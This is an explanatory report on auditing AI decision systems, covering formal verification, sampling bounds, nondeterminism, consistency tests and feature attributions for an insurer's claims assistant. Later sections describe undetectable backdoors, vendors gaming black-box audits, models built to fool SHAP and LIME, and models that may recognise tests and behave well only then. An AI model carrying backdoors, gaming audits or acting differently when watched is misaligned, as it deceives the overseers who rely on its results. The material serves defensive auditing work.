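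The requirement that researchers study most is local robustness. For a classifier f, an input x and a distance ε (epsilon), it states:

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most ε

Nobody can test every x′, because there are infinitely many. Bound propagation instead pushes whole ranges of values through the network. Take a toy network that scores a claim from two rescaled numbers, the strength of the evidence (e) and the delay in reporting (d):

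a = ReLU(e + d)
b = ReLU(e − d)
score = a + b − 1.5

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The network outputs "pay" if the score is above zero and "refer" otherwise. A claim with e = 1 and d = 0.2 scores 0.5, so the output is "pay".

| ε | Range of a | Range of b | Score, from adding the ranges | True range of the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.3 to 0.7 |
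| 0.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.2 | −0.3 to 1.3 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 to 1.8 | 0.2 to 1.4 | −0.7 to 1.7 | −0.1 to 1.1 |

At ε = 0.1, the lowest score is above zero, which proves that every claim in the range gets "pay". At ε = 0.2, adding the ranges is inconclusive because the sum combines the lowest a with the lowest b. These cannot occur together, since a is lowest when the delay is short and b is lowest when it is long. A more careful method keeps a and b as formulas in e and d. The delay then cancels out and the score becomes 2e − 1.5, whose minimum of 0.1 proves that every claim in this range also gets "pay". At ε = 0.3, a claim with e = 0.7 and d = 0.2 is a counterexample, because it scores −0.1 and gets "refer". *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) uses the same pair of sums to show how simple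 ranges can come out twice as wide as the true range.

In the toy network, ReLU never changes a number. In a larger one, many neurons receive inputs that could be positive or negative. The verifier can enclose each such neuron's output between straight lines, which loosens the bounds, or split the problem into a positive and a negative case. Splitting on thirty such neurons gives more than a billion combinations, and the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every instance quickly. Tools that never split are sound, meaning they do not certify a false property, but incomplete, meaning they may finish without an answer.

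### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual competition. α,β-CROWN won the latest one overall (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

| Networks | Parameters | Property | Winner's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same class when between one and all 150,528 pixel values change slightly | 18 of 18 proved |
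| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000 to 37 million | Limited error; larger inputs give larger outputs | 194 of 194 proved |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same class when each pixel value changes by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 proved |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Same class throughout a box around a sentence's rewordings | 418 proved, 662 refuted |

Each of the 18 proofs for the largest network applies only to inputs close to one image, not to the network as a whole. The type of network matters more than its size. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are hard to verify because they multiply together quantities that all depend on the input. The competition's transformers had only two or three layers, yet the winner proved 123 of the 200 cases and left 77 undecided. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but the winner's figure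 is safer. ACT gave ten wrong results on other benchmarks, and this benchmark would rarely expose a false proof because its designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

Verifiers are software and have bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues want tools to eventually output proofs that other programs can check. They also point out that many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, while real networks use rounded numbers. An input very close to a decision boundary can therefore be classified differently on different hardware.

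These results are good news for auditors of conventional enterprise models, because a credit-scoring network with a few dozen inputs is well within the size that tools can handle. Some useful properties compare two inputs. For example, a lender might require that a higher income, with everything else equal, never lowers the score. The competition's new specification format lets analysts state properties that involve several runs of the same network, which they need in order to check that answers to related questions agree. One new benchmark contained 50 such checks on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, and four tools found a counterexample in every case.

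The auditor needs the network's weights to do any of this. The insurer could give the auditor the weights of a scoring network it trained itself, but not those of the vendor's language model.

### Why "every paraphrase" resists proof

Suppose the insurer wants proof that its claims assistant gives the same recommendation however a customer words a claim. A robustness proof needs a precisely defined set of inputs, and "every paraphrase" is not precise enough. Limiting the number of changed words would not define the set correctly. A limit high enough to include "You heard from me about the water inside two weeks" as a paraphrase of "I did report the leak within 14 days" would also include "I did not report the leak within 14 days", which adds only one word but reverses the meaning.

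ISO/IEC give the set of all valid English sentences as an example of an unbounded domain. Limiting sentence length makes the set finite but not manageable. If each of 20 words in a claim has three acceptable synonyms, the claim can be worded in more than a trillion ways.

Researchers can avoid some of this difficulty by working with embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent text inside a model. For the competition's sentence classifiers, the benchmark's designers generated rewordings of each sentence, computed their embeddings with a separate language model, and drew the smallest box that contained them all. A proof then covers every point in the box, but a new rewording may fall outside it. A refutation is also hard to interpret, because the counterexample may not correspond to any sentence. The proof does not cover the separate language model that produces the embeddings.

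*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies similar methods inside a language model. It certifies how attention heads, the components that determine how much weight each word gets, behave when the embeddings change slightly. This comes closer to the part of internal consistency that concerns activations. The paper's largest detailed experiments use GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The certified region typically extends only 3–7% of the way to the nearest different token, so it contains no other sentence.

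Zhang and colleagues also certified GPT-2's choice of next token within such a region. They succeeded in 45 of 50 cases when comparing only the 20 most likely tokens, and in 20 of 50 when comparing the whole vocabulary. These results rely on a sampled estimate of one error term, with a safety margin, so they are not full proofs. In a separate experiment on a much smaller model, they enclosed five paraphrases of a sentence in a single region. They could certify an attention head's highest-weighted token in at most 57% of cases.

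Generated text also makes certification harder. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026), which is about tampering with training data, explains that certificates designed for classifiers suit such text poorly because each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, and because two different outputs can mean the same thing. An assistant that answers only "pay", "refuse" or "refer" avoids the problem of different outputs with the same meaning, but if it writes out its reasons first, each token still affects the ones after it.

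A weaker requirement is more practical. *Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) considers random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning, instead of every possible change. Such changes cause a systematic shift inside the model, and correcting for it increased the share of examples that could be certified. The paper leaves long-form text to future work.

An auditor can also check whether an assistant is consistent across a finite list of wordings by testing each one. If the assistant runs deterministically and gives the same recommendation for all 200 wordings on an agreed list, this proves that it is consistent for those wordings in that configuration. Claims about wordings outside the list need statistics.

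### What a clean sample guarantees

Suppose that a fraction p of the insurer's claims would get a different recommendation on resubmission. The auditor draws n claims independently and at random, resubmits each one, and sees no reversals. Each claim had a chance of 1 − p of passing, so the chance that all of them passed was (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

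(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

If none of 300 tested claims reverses, the upper limit on the reversal rate is 3/300, or 1%, which is still about 100 of the insurer's 10,000 claims a month. As a check, if exactly 1% of claims would reverse, the chance of seeing no reversals in 300 claims is 0.99³⁰⁰, or 4.9%.

The 95% means that a system with a reversal rate above 1% would pass such a test less than 5% of the time. The probability that a system that passes has a rate below 1% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what the auditor knew beforehand.

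Stricter limits require many more claims. The auditor needs about 3,000 clean claims to lower the limit to 0.1%, and about 30,000, or three months' worth, to lower it to 0.01%. A single reversal among the 300 claims raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The limit is also an average over all claims, and failures can cluster in one type of claim. If 2% of claims come from farmhouses, a sample of 300 will contain about six. Even if all six are clean, the reversal rate for farmhouses could be as high as 39%.

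An unrepresentative sample weakens the bound more. Suppose 80% of claims arrive through the website and 20% by telephone, and the auditor samples only the website. The 1% bound then applies only to website claims. The sample gives no information about telephone claims, all of which might reverse, so the bound for the whole business is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 100%, or 20.8%. Similar claims also weaken the bound. If 100 of the 300 describe the same storm in nearly the same words, they provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated claims.

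The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. If the vendor changes the model on 1 August, a sample from July cannot support a limit for August, no matter how large the sample is. The insurer could argue that the new model is similar, but would need separate evidence to show this.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), the draft of Part 3 in the same series, makes several of these conditions requirements. Organisations must set thresholds before the assessment, use representative data, and repeat the assessment during operation at intervals that match the risk. The draft calls statistical methods "not sound", meaning they can miss a violation, but they can explore far more of the input space than formal methods.

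The same bound works for paraphrases. The auditor draws 300 claims and uses a fixed program to produce one random rewording of each. If no recommendation changes, the 1% bound applies to rewordings from that program, but not necessarily to customers' own wording, which may be quite different.

### Backdoors that efficient tests cannot find

A random sample gives information about ordinary claims but almost none about inputs designed to trigger a hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that such behaviours can be impossible to detect in practice.

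In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and keeps a secret key. With the key, it can change a few digits in any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the classifier approves the loan. It could then sell this service to applicants.

One construction alters a classifier using digital signatures, which let software check that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The altered classifier checks whether certain small details of the input form a valid signature. If they do, it gives the answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the two classifiers differ. The construction works for any model, but the proof assumes that the tester can only submit queries, has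 limited computing power and cannot break the signature scheme.

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved a stronger result for two simple kinds of network that rely on randomly chosen features. Even a tester who has the weights and the training data cannot tell a backdoored version of these networks from a clean one. The dishonest trainer follows the normal training procedure and tampers only with its random numbers. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve, and it does not cover today's large language models.

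Undetectable backdoors limit formal verification. Suppose a training method produces robust networks, and someone can make backdoored copies that no efficient program can tell apart from them. A sound verifier cannot certify the copies. If it is also efficient, it must fail to certify nearly all the robust networks too, since otherwise its verdicts could be used to tell the two apart. Such a verifier never gives a false proof, but it is useless for networks of that kind.

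A client can still try to disable a backdoor without finding it. It can supply the random numbers for training and require proof that the trainer followed the procedure, but this helps little when the trainer also contributes the expertise. It can train the finished model a little further, but the signature backdoor can be built to survive that. The client can also add random noise to each input before classification, which works only if it knows roughly how large the attacker's changes are.

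### Companies that answer auditors differently

A company can cheat more simply by recognising the auditor. Suppose the claims assistant saves every answer it gives the auditor's account and repeats that answer whenever the same claim comes back. The auditor resubmits 300 claims and finds no reversals, while customers still get a new random draw each time. The 1% limit then applies only to the saved answers. This can also happen unintentionally, because companies often save answers to reduce costs.

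Most of the theory concerns fairness audits, but the reasoning also applies to consistency. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who sees only the answers a company returns through a dedicated audit channel. If the company knows the queries and the measure, it can return any set of answers that meets the threshold, and the auditor cannot detect the substitution. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) concludes that a company with a large enough model can always manipulate a black-box audit without losing much accuracy. According to *Fairness Auditing* (2026), earlier work proved that for sufficiently flexible models, no black-box strategy for choosing queries can do better than uniform random sampling.

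The company may need to change very few answers to pass an audit. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, consider an audit that compares how often two groups get a favourable decision. If the gap between the groups exceeds the allowed limit, the minimum number of changes needed to hide this is the excess multiplied by the number of queries in the smaller group. With 400 queries split equally between the groups, hiding an excess of one percentage point takes two changed answers (0.01 × 200).

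The auditor can plant canaries, which are queries whose true answers it already knows from another source. If the company changes m of n answers and cannot recognise the k canaries, the chance of catching it is

1 − (1 − m/n)ᵏ

The calculation is the same as for the clean sample, with m/n as the failure rate. If the company makes two changes in 400, 20 canaries detect this about 10% of the time, and 100 canaries about 39%.

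Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test set instead. The company must answer a much larger set of queries, and the auditor reads only some of the answers, using a cryptographic technique called private information retrieval to keep the company from learning which. Because the company can't tell which two answers matter, it has to falsify many more, which makes the canaries more likely to expose it.

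### How far the worst cases apply

These worst-case theorems show what a determined cheat could do, but most vendors have little reason to plant a backdoor in a claims assistant. Selective answers are still a practical concern. Godinot and colleagues cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements, then ran the same searches and deleted what it found, so the regulators saw fewer scam advertisements than the public did.

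Each theorem also depends on assumptions that an audit contract can change. The signature backdoor is proved undetectable only for testers who are limited to queries, so an auditor with white-box access might find the code that checks signatures. To keep the company from recognising test cases and preparing answers, the auditor can submit them through ordinary customer accounts, at irregular times and in the same format as real claims. The auditor can also take claims from the insurer's logs that customers submitted before the audit was announced, resubmit them, and compare the new answers with the recorded ones. Attestation, cryptographically signed evidence of which model ran, could confirm that auditors and customers reached the same model, but it would not expose a backdoor already in that model.

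## Experiments that test whether answers stay the same

An auditor who resubmits 300 claims can estimate an upper limit on how often answers change, but the count doesn't explain the changes. The software may have drawn a different token at random, or the vendor's servers may have been busier. Auditors can separate some of these causes with black-box experiments. The easiest experiments repeat an input exactly. Harder ones change the input in ways that should not affect the answer, or ask several questions whose answers should be consistent with each other.

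### Why answers vary at temperature zero

At a temperature of zero, a language model picks the token with the highest score. The scores can still shift because computers round when they add, so the order of the additions can change the result. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits and adds 4 to 1,000 rounds 1,004 down to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and then rounds 1,008 up to 1,010. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model needs billions of additions for each token, and their order affects the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

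*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, argued that identical requests can get different answers because servers process them in batches of different sizes. A server groups requests from different customers, and its kernels (the small programs that do the arithmetic on the chip) split up their sums differently depending on the batch size. The insurer's claim could therefore get one answer on Monday morning and another on Sunday night, depending on how many other requests arrived with it. Engineers had often blamed chips that run many calculations at once and add up the results in whatever order they finish, but a graphics chip that repeats the same large matrix multiplication gets identical results every time.

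The lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to a large open-weight model from 2025. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are correct, so counting distinct texts makes the model look less stable than it is.

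In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave two open-weight models 1,319 school mathematics problems at three levels of server load, again at temperature zero, and counted how often the text and the final answer changed. With ordinary settings, Qwen3-30B-A3B's text changed on 790 problems and its final answer on 33, or 2.5%. For Llama-3.1-70B, a 2024 model, the text changed on 484 and the answer on 16. Qwen's accuracy stayed between 93.7% and 94.0% throughout, so an auditor who compared only accuracy would have seen almost no change.

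### What exact repetition costs

Batch-invariant kernels add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman came out identical. A smaller model took 42 seconds to write 1,000 short responses with these kernels, compared with 26 seconds with standard settings, although the lab had made little effort to optimise the kernels.

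Deterministic processing can also slow down other customers' requests. In an experiment from *LLM-42* (2026), throughput for the whole batch fell by 56% when one request that needed deterministic output joined ten that did not. The paper suggests this may be why providers mostly keep deterministic processing for debugging and verification. Its method generates text at normal speed, rechecks the tokens with a fixed order of addition, and redoes any that differ. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads batches to a constant size, so the standard kernels always split their sums the same way.

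Xin and colleagues point out that batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same answer if the serving software chooses among them based on the batch. Two popular serving programs have deterministic modes that avoid this by using one conservative kernel for each operation. In the *Detent* tests, these modes took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as normal settings. Detent fixes the choice of kernel in advance but keeps the fast kernels, and took only 4% to 17% longer than normal settings. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, also describes batch-invariant kernels with very little overhead. Given these results, a vendor that says in late 2026 that exact repetition is too expensive should be able to show its own measurements.

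A model can repeat its answers exactly even at a temperature above zero. Software generates its random draws from a starting number called a seed, so the same seed produces the same draws. Xin and colleagues generated 512 answers at temperature 1 and later reproduced every one, bit for bit, in different batches. A vendor could use this to let an assistant vary its wording and still regenerate a disputed answer. Exact repetition is guaranteed only within one deployment, because a different model, software version, type of chip or number of chips can change the order of addition again.

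The insurer cannot install any of this on its vendor's servers, but it can ask for a deterministic mode. Its auditor can also spread the repeat submissions over busy and quiet hours, because submissions all sent within five minutes may run under similar server load and make the assistant look more consistent than it is.

### Agreement rate and pass^k

The agreement rate is the chance that two runs on the same input give the same answer. To calculate it, square the probability of each possible answer and add the squares. If a claim gets its usual answer 95% of the time and one other answer otherwise:

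two runs agree: 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905
five runs all agree: 0.95⁵ + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.774

An assistant that sounds 95% reliable therefore contradicts itself on this claim in nearly one set of five runs out of four.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) rescale agreement for tasks that either succeed or fail. If the chance of success is p, outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², which is 0 when success and failure are equally likely and 1 when the outcome never varies. At p = 0.95, it is 0.81.

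Measuring agreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers, but measuring pass^k does, because pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. For one task it equals pᵏ, where p is the chance that a single run succeeds, and for a set of tasks it is the average of those values. Rabanser and colleagues credit the measure to a 2024 paper by Yao and colleagues. In the claim example above, where "pay" is the usual answer, pass^5 is 77% if "pay" is correct and about three in ten million if the rarer answer is correct. The agreement rate is 90.5% in both cases.

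Auditors have to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Suppose a claim succeeds in nine runs out of ten. It is better to estimate pass^5 by counting the possible groups of five runs than by raising 0.9 to the fifth power, which gives 59% and tends to overstate pass^5. Of the 252 possible groups, 126 leave out the failure, so the estimate is 50%.

Systems with the same average success can also fail in very different ways. If every claim has a 90% chance of the right answer, pass^5 is 59%. If nine claims in ten are always answered correctly and the tenth is always answered wrongly, average success and pass^5 are both 90%. The insurer would want to treat these cases differently. Errors in the first case can affect any customer, and running a claim several times would show that the answer is uncertain. Repeated runs would not reveal the errors in the second case, which affect the same customers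 every time.

The auditor also has to decide what counts as the same answer. *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models* (Nicholson, 2026) describes separate measures for identical text and identical answers, which Atil and colleagues proposed in 2025. In the *Detent* experiment, Qwen's text agreed across the three load levels on 40% of problems, but its final answers agreed on 97.5%. For the claims assistant, the recommendation should match every time, but the wording of the reasons probably need not.

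### Changing a claim without changing the right answer

Customers rarely send the same text twice, so auditors also use metamorphic tests, which change an input in a way that should have a known effect, or no effect, on the output.

| Change to a household claim | What should happen |
|---|---|
| "A pipe burst" becomes "we had a burst pipe" | Same recommendation |
| The prompt lists "refuse" before "pay" instead of after it | Same recommendation |
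| The customer mentions being a retired teacher | Same recommendation |
| The date of the damage moves to before the policy began | "Pay" becomes "refuse" or "refer" |

The last row is there to catch a system that ignores its input. An assistant that pays every claim would pass the other three.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, ran a large test of this kind on a task close to the insurer's. The test used complaints that American consumers had sent to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator. Two language models, instructed to preserve every fact, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three kinds of place, two levels of education and three levels of socioeconomic status. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and money. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the newer GPT-5-mini each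 returned a single choice, while a system called Jev returned a probability for each option.

Priest registered the main hypotheses in advance and tested them once, on 1,000 complaints set aside for that test. The figures below come from a further, unregistered analysis.

| System | Versions awarded money | Pairs of versions with different money decisions | Complaints where the 36 versions were not unanimous |
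|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev, set to match each rate | 8.6% or 11.4% | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

The middle column looks reassuring partly because most complaints get no money in any style. If GPT-5-mini had awarded money at random to the same 11.4% of complaints, two versions of a complaint would have differed about 20% of the time (2 × 0.114 × 0.886). They actually differed 6.3% of the time, nearly a third of that rate.

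Little of this variation showed up in group averages, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Complaints written in older, college-educated and higher-status styles got slightly more generous remedies, but across the 1,000 complaints, no group's rate of monetary awards differed from its counterpart's by more than half a percentage point. An auditor who looked only for discrimination between groups would have reported small gaps and missed that, for more than a fifth of complaints, whether GPT-5-mini awarded money could depend on the wording.

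Some of the disagreement has nothing to do with style. When Priest resubmitted identical texts to GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, 2.8% of the choices among the three remedies changed. Jev's probabilities allow a finer comparison. On average, scoring the same text twice moved 2.1% of the probability from one remedy to another, and reversing the order of the options moved 5.8%. Replacing one model's rewrite of a complaint with another model's moved 9.1% when both imitated the same kind of person and 9.2% when they imitated different kinds. Almost any rewording had an effect, and changing the persona added very little to it.

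These results depend on whether the rewrites kept the facts. To check this, Priest had two other models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.2, compare the originals with the rewrites. Both caught at least 98% of the changes Priest planted as a test. Claude flagged a material change in 3.3% of the ordinary rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%, but they seldom flagged the same ones, so the true rate is uncertain. Removing every flagged rewrite reduced disagreement only from 5.0% to 4.7% of pairs for GPT-4o-mini. This is fairly good evidence that altered facts do not explain most of the instability, but it covers only 40 complaints and none of the rewrites judged by GPT-5-mini, which had the highest disagreement rate in the table.

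The three systems did respond to facts. Adding a documented bank error, rather than making the problem the customer's own mistake, changed the outcome at least 49 times as much as the largest difference between personas did.

One remedy is to rewrite every complaint in the same plain style before deciding it. For GPT-4o-mini, this cut the education gap by 94% and the status gap by 87%, but it had no clear effect on the stability of individual decisions, because the standardised text is itself another paraphrase. Taking a majority vote over three standard styles lowered disagreement only from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

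Option order affects larger models too. Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026), in *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, gave 27 models ten dilemmas about conflicting values, each in 21 wordings and with the two options in both orders. They excluded four models that made the same choice in both orders less than 70% of the time. That threshold is generous, since choosing at random would score about 50%. But the 1,649 people who answered the same dilemmas made the same choice only 79% of the time on average, and they took longer on the dilemmas where they switched. Switching may reflect indifference when a question has no clear right answer, but it would be a fault when the policy plainly covers the claim.

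### Answers that have to fit together

Some contradictions show up only when the auditor compares answers to different questions. Suppose the auditor asks the assistant for the probability that a claim is valid and gets 70%, then asks in a separate conversation for the probability that it is invalid and gets 45%. These should sum to 100% but sum to 115%, so the auditor can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing anything about the claim.

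*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea for tasks where people cannot easily judge whether an answer is correct. In its experiments, a chess engine gave opposing evaluations of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would get worse and then better, although a record can only improve. A model acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a felony to the defendant's record.

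A follow-up by Paleka and colleagues, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), measured the severity of a contradiction by the profit a trader could make by betting against it. If a forecaster gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance, a trader can sell it a £1 bet on each for 60p, collect £1.20 and pay out at most £1. More consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate, but consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the negation check perfectly.

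Those experiments used models that are well out of date, so their failure rates don't carry over to current systems. The checks are cheap enough to rerun on the model the insurer is renting. Each question should go in a separate conversation, because if the first answer is in the same conversation, the model can subtract it from 100%. The auditor should also ask each question several times and compare the averages, or run-to-run variation will look like a logical inconsistency.

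More recent work tests whether answers differ when they should. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) contains 135 pairs of office scenarios for agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps by calling tools such as email. In one scenario, the agent receives a memo with a request to forward a client's contact list. The scenarios in each pair differ in one detail, such as whether the system has verified the memo's author, which makes the request legitimate in only one of them. Even with all the relevant information, ten leading models from spring 2026 got both scenarios right in only 49% of pairs. In another 50%, they did the same thing in both scenarios, usually carrying out neither request. A paraphrase test would count this behaviour as consistent, so auditors should include changes that should alter the answer.

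### How much agents vary between runs

Agents have more opportunities to vary, because each step depends on earlier ones. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 20 steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, it completes the task 82% of the time.

*SUDOBENCH* directly measures repeatability. In one condition, the researchers hid the detail that distinguished the two halves of each pair, so each model received identical input twice. The models still acted in one half but not the other in about 10% of pairs. In a separate check on five open-weight models, Siu and colleagues ran the whole benchmark five times. A single run's score differed from the five-run average by a mean of 3 percentage points. Individual results can still change between runs when overall scores are this steady. In a sample of 15 pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 got the same result in all five runs for 12 pairs, and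 Qwen 3.6 Plus did so for 14.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found more variation. On 50 repeated tasks, scores varied between runs for 18% of tasks with the most consistent agent and 46% with the least consistent. Of 24 tasks that passed at least once, only 12 passed every time. Tasks with a recorded pass tended to score lower when repeated, and those with a recorded failure tended to score higher, so the average hardly changed. However, the successful runs a vendor shows a customer may include some that passed by luck.

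Results from repeated runs are harder to interpret when the tasks are difficult. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) ran seven current models five times each on 100 programming tasks. On 80 of the tasks, no model earned full credit in all five runs. Many of these failures may reflect a lack of ability rather than inconsistency, because the researchers deliberately selected tasks that current models find hard. To measure inconsistency, an auditor should count separately the tasks that an agent sometimes passes and sometimes fails.

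Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy had risen much faster. They published this in February 2026, so newer models may do better. Their most useful contribution for auditors is to compare which actions an agent takes in each run, and in what order, as well as the result. For example, a claims agent might refuse the same claim twice but look up the policy only once, so one refusal would have no proper basis even though the outcomes match.

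*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that firms set minimum results before the repeated runs begin, and report each measure separately instead of combining them into one score. Both are sensible rules. If the insurer's auditor sees the results before setting a minimum, 96% agreement can easily become the standard because the assistant achieved it. A combined score could let very steady running costs make up for unsteady decisions.

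### Consistent answers can still be wrong

The oldest objection to all these tests is that a consistent system can still be wrong. An agent that fails every task in the same way gets a perfect score of 1 for outcome consistency. Making a system more repeatable can even make its results worse. If a system usually rejects a valid claim but occasionally approves it, switching to deterministic output may remove the customer's only chance of being paid.

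When two versions of a complaint state the same facts and only one decision is right, a system that decides them differently has made at least one mistake. The error rate must therefore be at least half the disagreement rate, which for GPT-5-mini in Priest's experiment means at least 3% of versions. An auditor can calculate this minimum without an answer key, but needs one to tell which decisions are wrong. The true error rate could be much higher, because the comparison can't detect errors that the system repeats in every version.

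This argument does not hold when either decision on a complaint would be defensible, because disagreement then does not prove a mistake. It still means that the insurer treated two customers with the same case differently, which it may have promised not to do.

### A model may recognise a test

A model that can detect when it is being tested could behave well only during tests. Some models write that they may be in a test during alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

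Alignment evaluations often place a model in unusual situations where it has an opportunity to misbehave. If the model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere, which is a serious problem for these evaluations. But a model that voices this suspicion has not necessarily acted differently because of it. The problem may also be smaller in an insurance audit, where a test claim for a burst pipe looks like any other burst pipe claim.

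Submitting each version of a claim in a separate conversation also gives a consistency test some protection, because the model has no access to the other versions or its earlier decisions. It might still infer that it is being tested and answer more carefully. The protection disappears if the assistant keeps a memory between conversations or can search past claims, so the auditor should check for both before starting.

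Auditors can test for the effect directly with one more metamorphic test. They submit ordinary claims unchanged, then again with a line saying that the claim is part of an audit. The added line should not affect the recommendations. If recommendations change more often than they do between plain repeats, the assistant is sensitive to signs of testing, and auditors should give less weight to results from any test it could have detected. If they don't, the doubt is reduced but not removed, because the assistant may have treated the claims as a test both times.

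## Experiments on whether a model's stated reasons are the real ones

An auditor can repeat and alter inputs to see whether a recommendation changes, but this doesn't show what the assistant based it on. Companies often provide a software-generated explanation. It can cite the right policy clause without giving the real reason for the recommendation, so auditors test it by intervention, as when the auditor of the refused claim changed the reporting date and then the postcode.

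### How SHAP and LIME explain a score

Lenders and fraud teams mostly use models that turn a few dozen features into a score. Feature attribution gives each feature a number for how far it pushed one score up or down. The best-known methods are SHAP (2017) and LIME (2016). *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), which covers credit risk, describes both as widely deployed in finance.

SHAP adds the features one at a time and averages each feature's effect over every possible order. Suppose a fraud model gives an average payment a score of 20. A new delivery address alone adds 10 points, a large amount alone adds 20, and the two together add 50.

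| Order | Effect of new address | Effect of large amount |
|---|---|---|
| Address added first | 10 | 40 |
| Amount added first | 30 | 20 |
| SHAP value (the average) | 20 | 30 |

The SHAP values always sum to the difference between this score and the average, which is 50 points here. LIME instead makes many randomly altered copies of the payment, scores them with the model, and fits a simple weighted sum that approximates the model near the original payment.

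Auditors can test an attribution by removing the feature, usually by replacing it with a typical value, and measuring how far the score moves. The change need not equal the feature's SHAP value. For example, removing the new address lowers the score by 30 points, from 70 to 40, although its SHAP value is 20. Auditors should therefore check whether removing features with large attributions moves the score more than removing features with small ones. However, removing a postcode may change the score little if the model can infer the neighbourhood from the house price.

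### Attributions that disagree or mislead

*When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) reviews evidence that SHAP's results depend on how the data represent a feature, such as whether age is recorded in years or in bands. LIME's results depend on which altered copies of the input it randomly draws. Different methods often disagree about the same prediction, and practitioners then choose between them by rules of thumb. A lender could therefore run several methods and show the auditor the most convenient result, unless the lender and auditor agree on the method and its settings beforehand.

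The stability of explanations also depends on the lender's choice of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) scored the stability of LIME explanations on a German credit dataset, with higher scores meaning more stable. Explanations scored 0.79 for a random forest and 0.64 for LightGBM, another model built from decision trees.

A company can also manipulate attributions. SHAP and LIME both query the model with artificial combinations of features, many of which no real applicant would have. Slack and colleagues showed how to exploit this in 2020, and *SHLIME* (2025) revisits their work. The company builds a model that discriminates against real applicants but switches to a harmless rule when an input looks artificial, so the explanation mostly describes the harmless rule.

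*Rule of Thumb* (2026) tested SHAP on a model built to hide its use of race. SHAP ranked a meaningless dummy feature first in 87% of explanations and race first in 4%. The paper's own method ranked race first in 90.5%. An auditor can also test the model without relying on an explanation, by changing only the applicant's race in real applications and comparing the decisions. Such inputs are harder for the model to distinguish from real applications.

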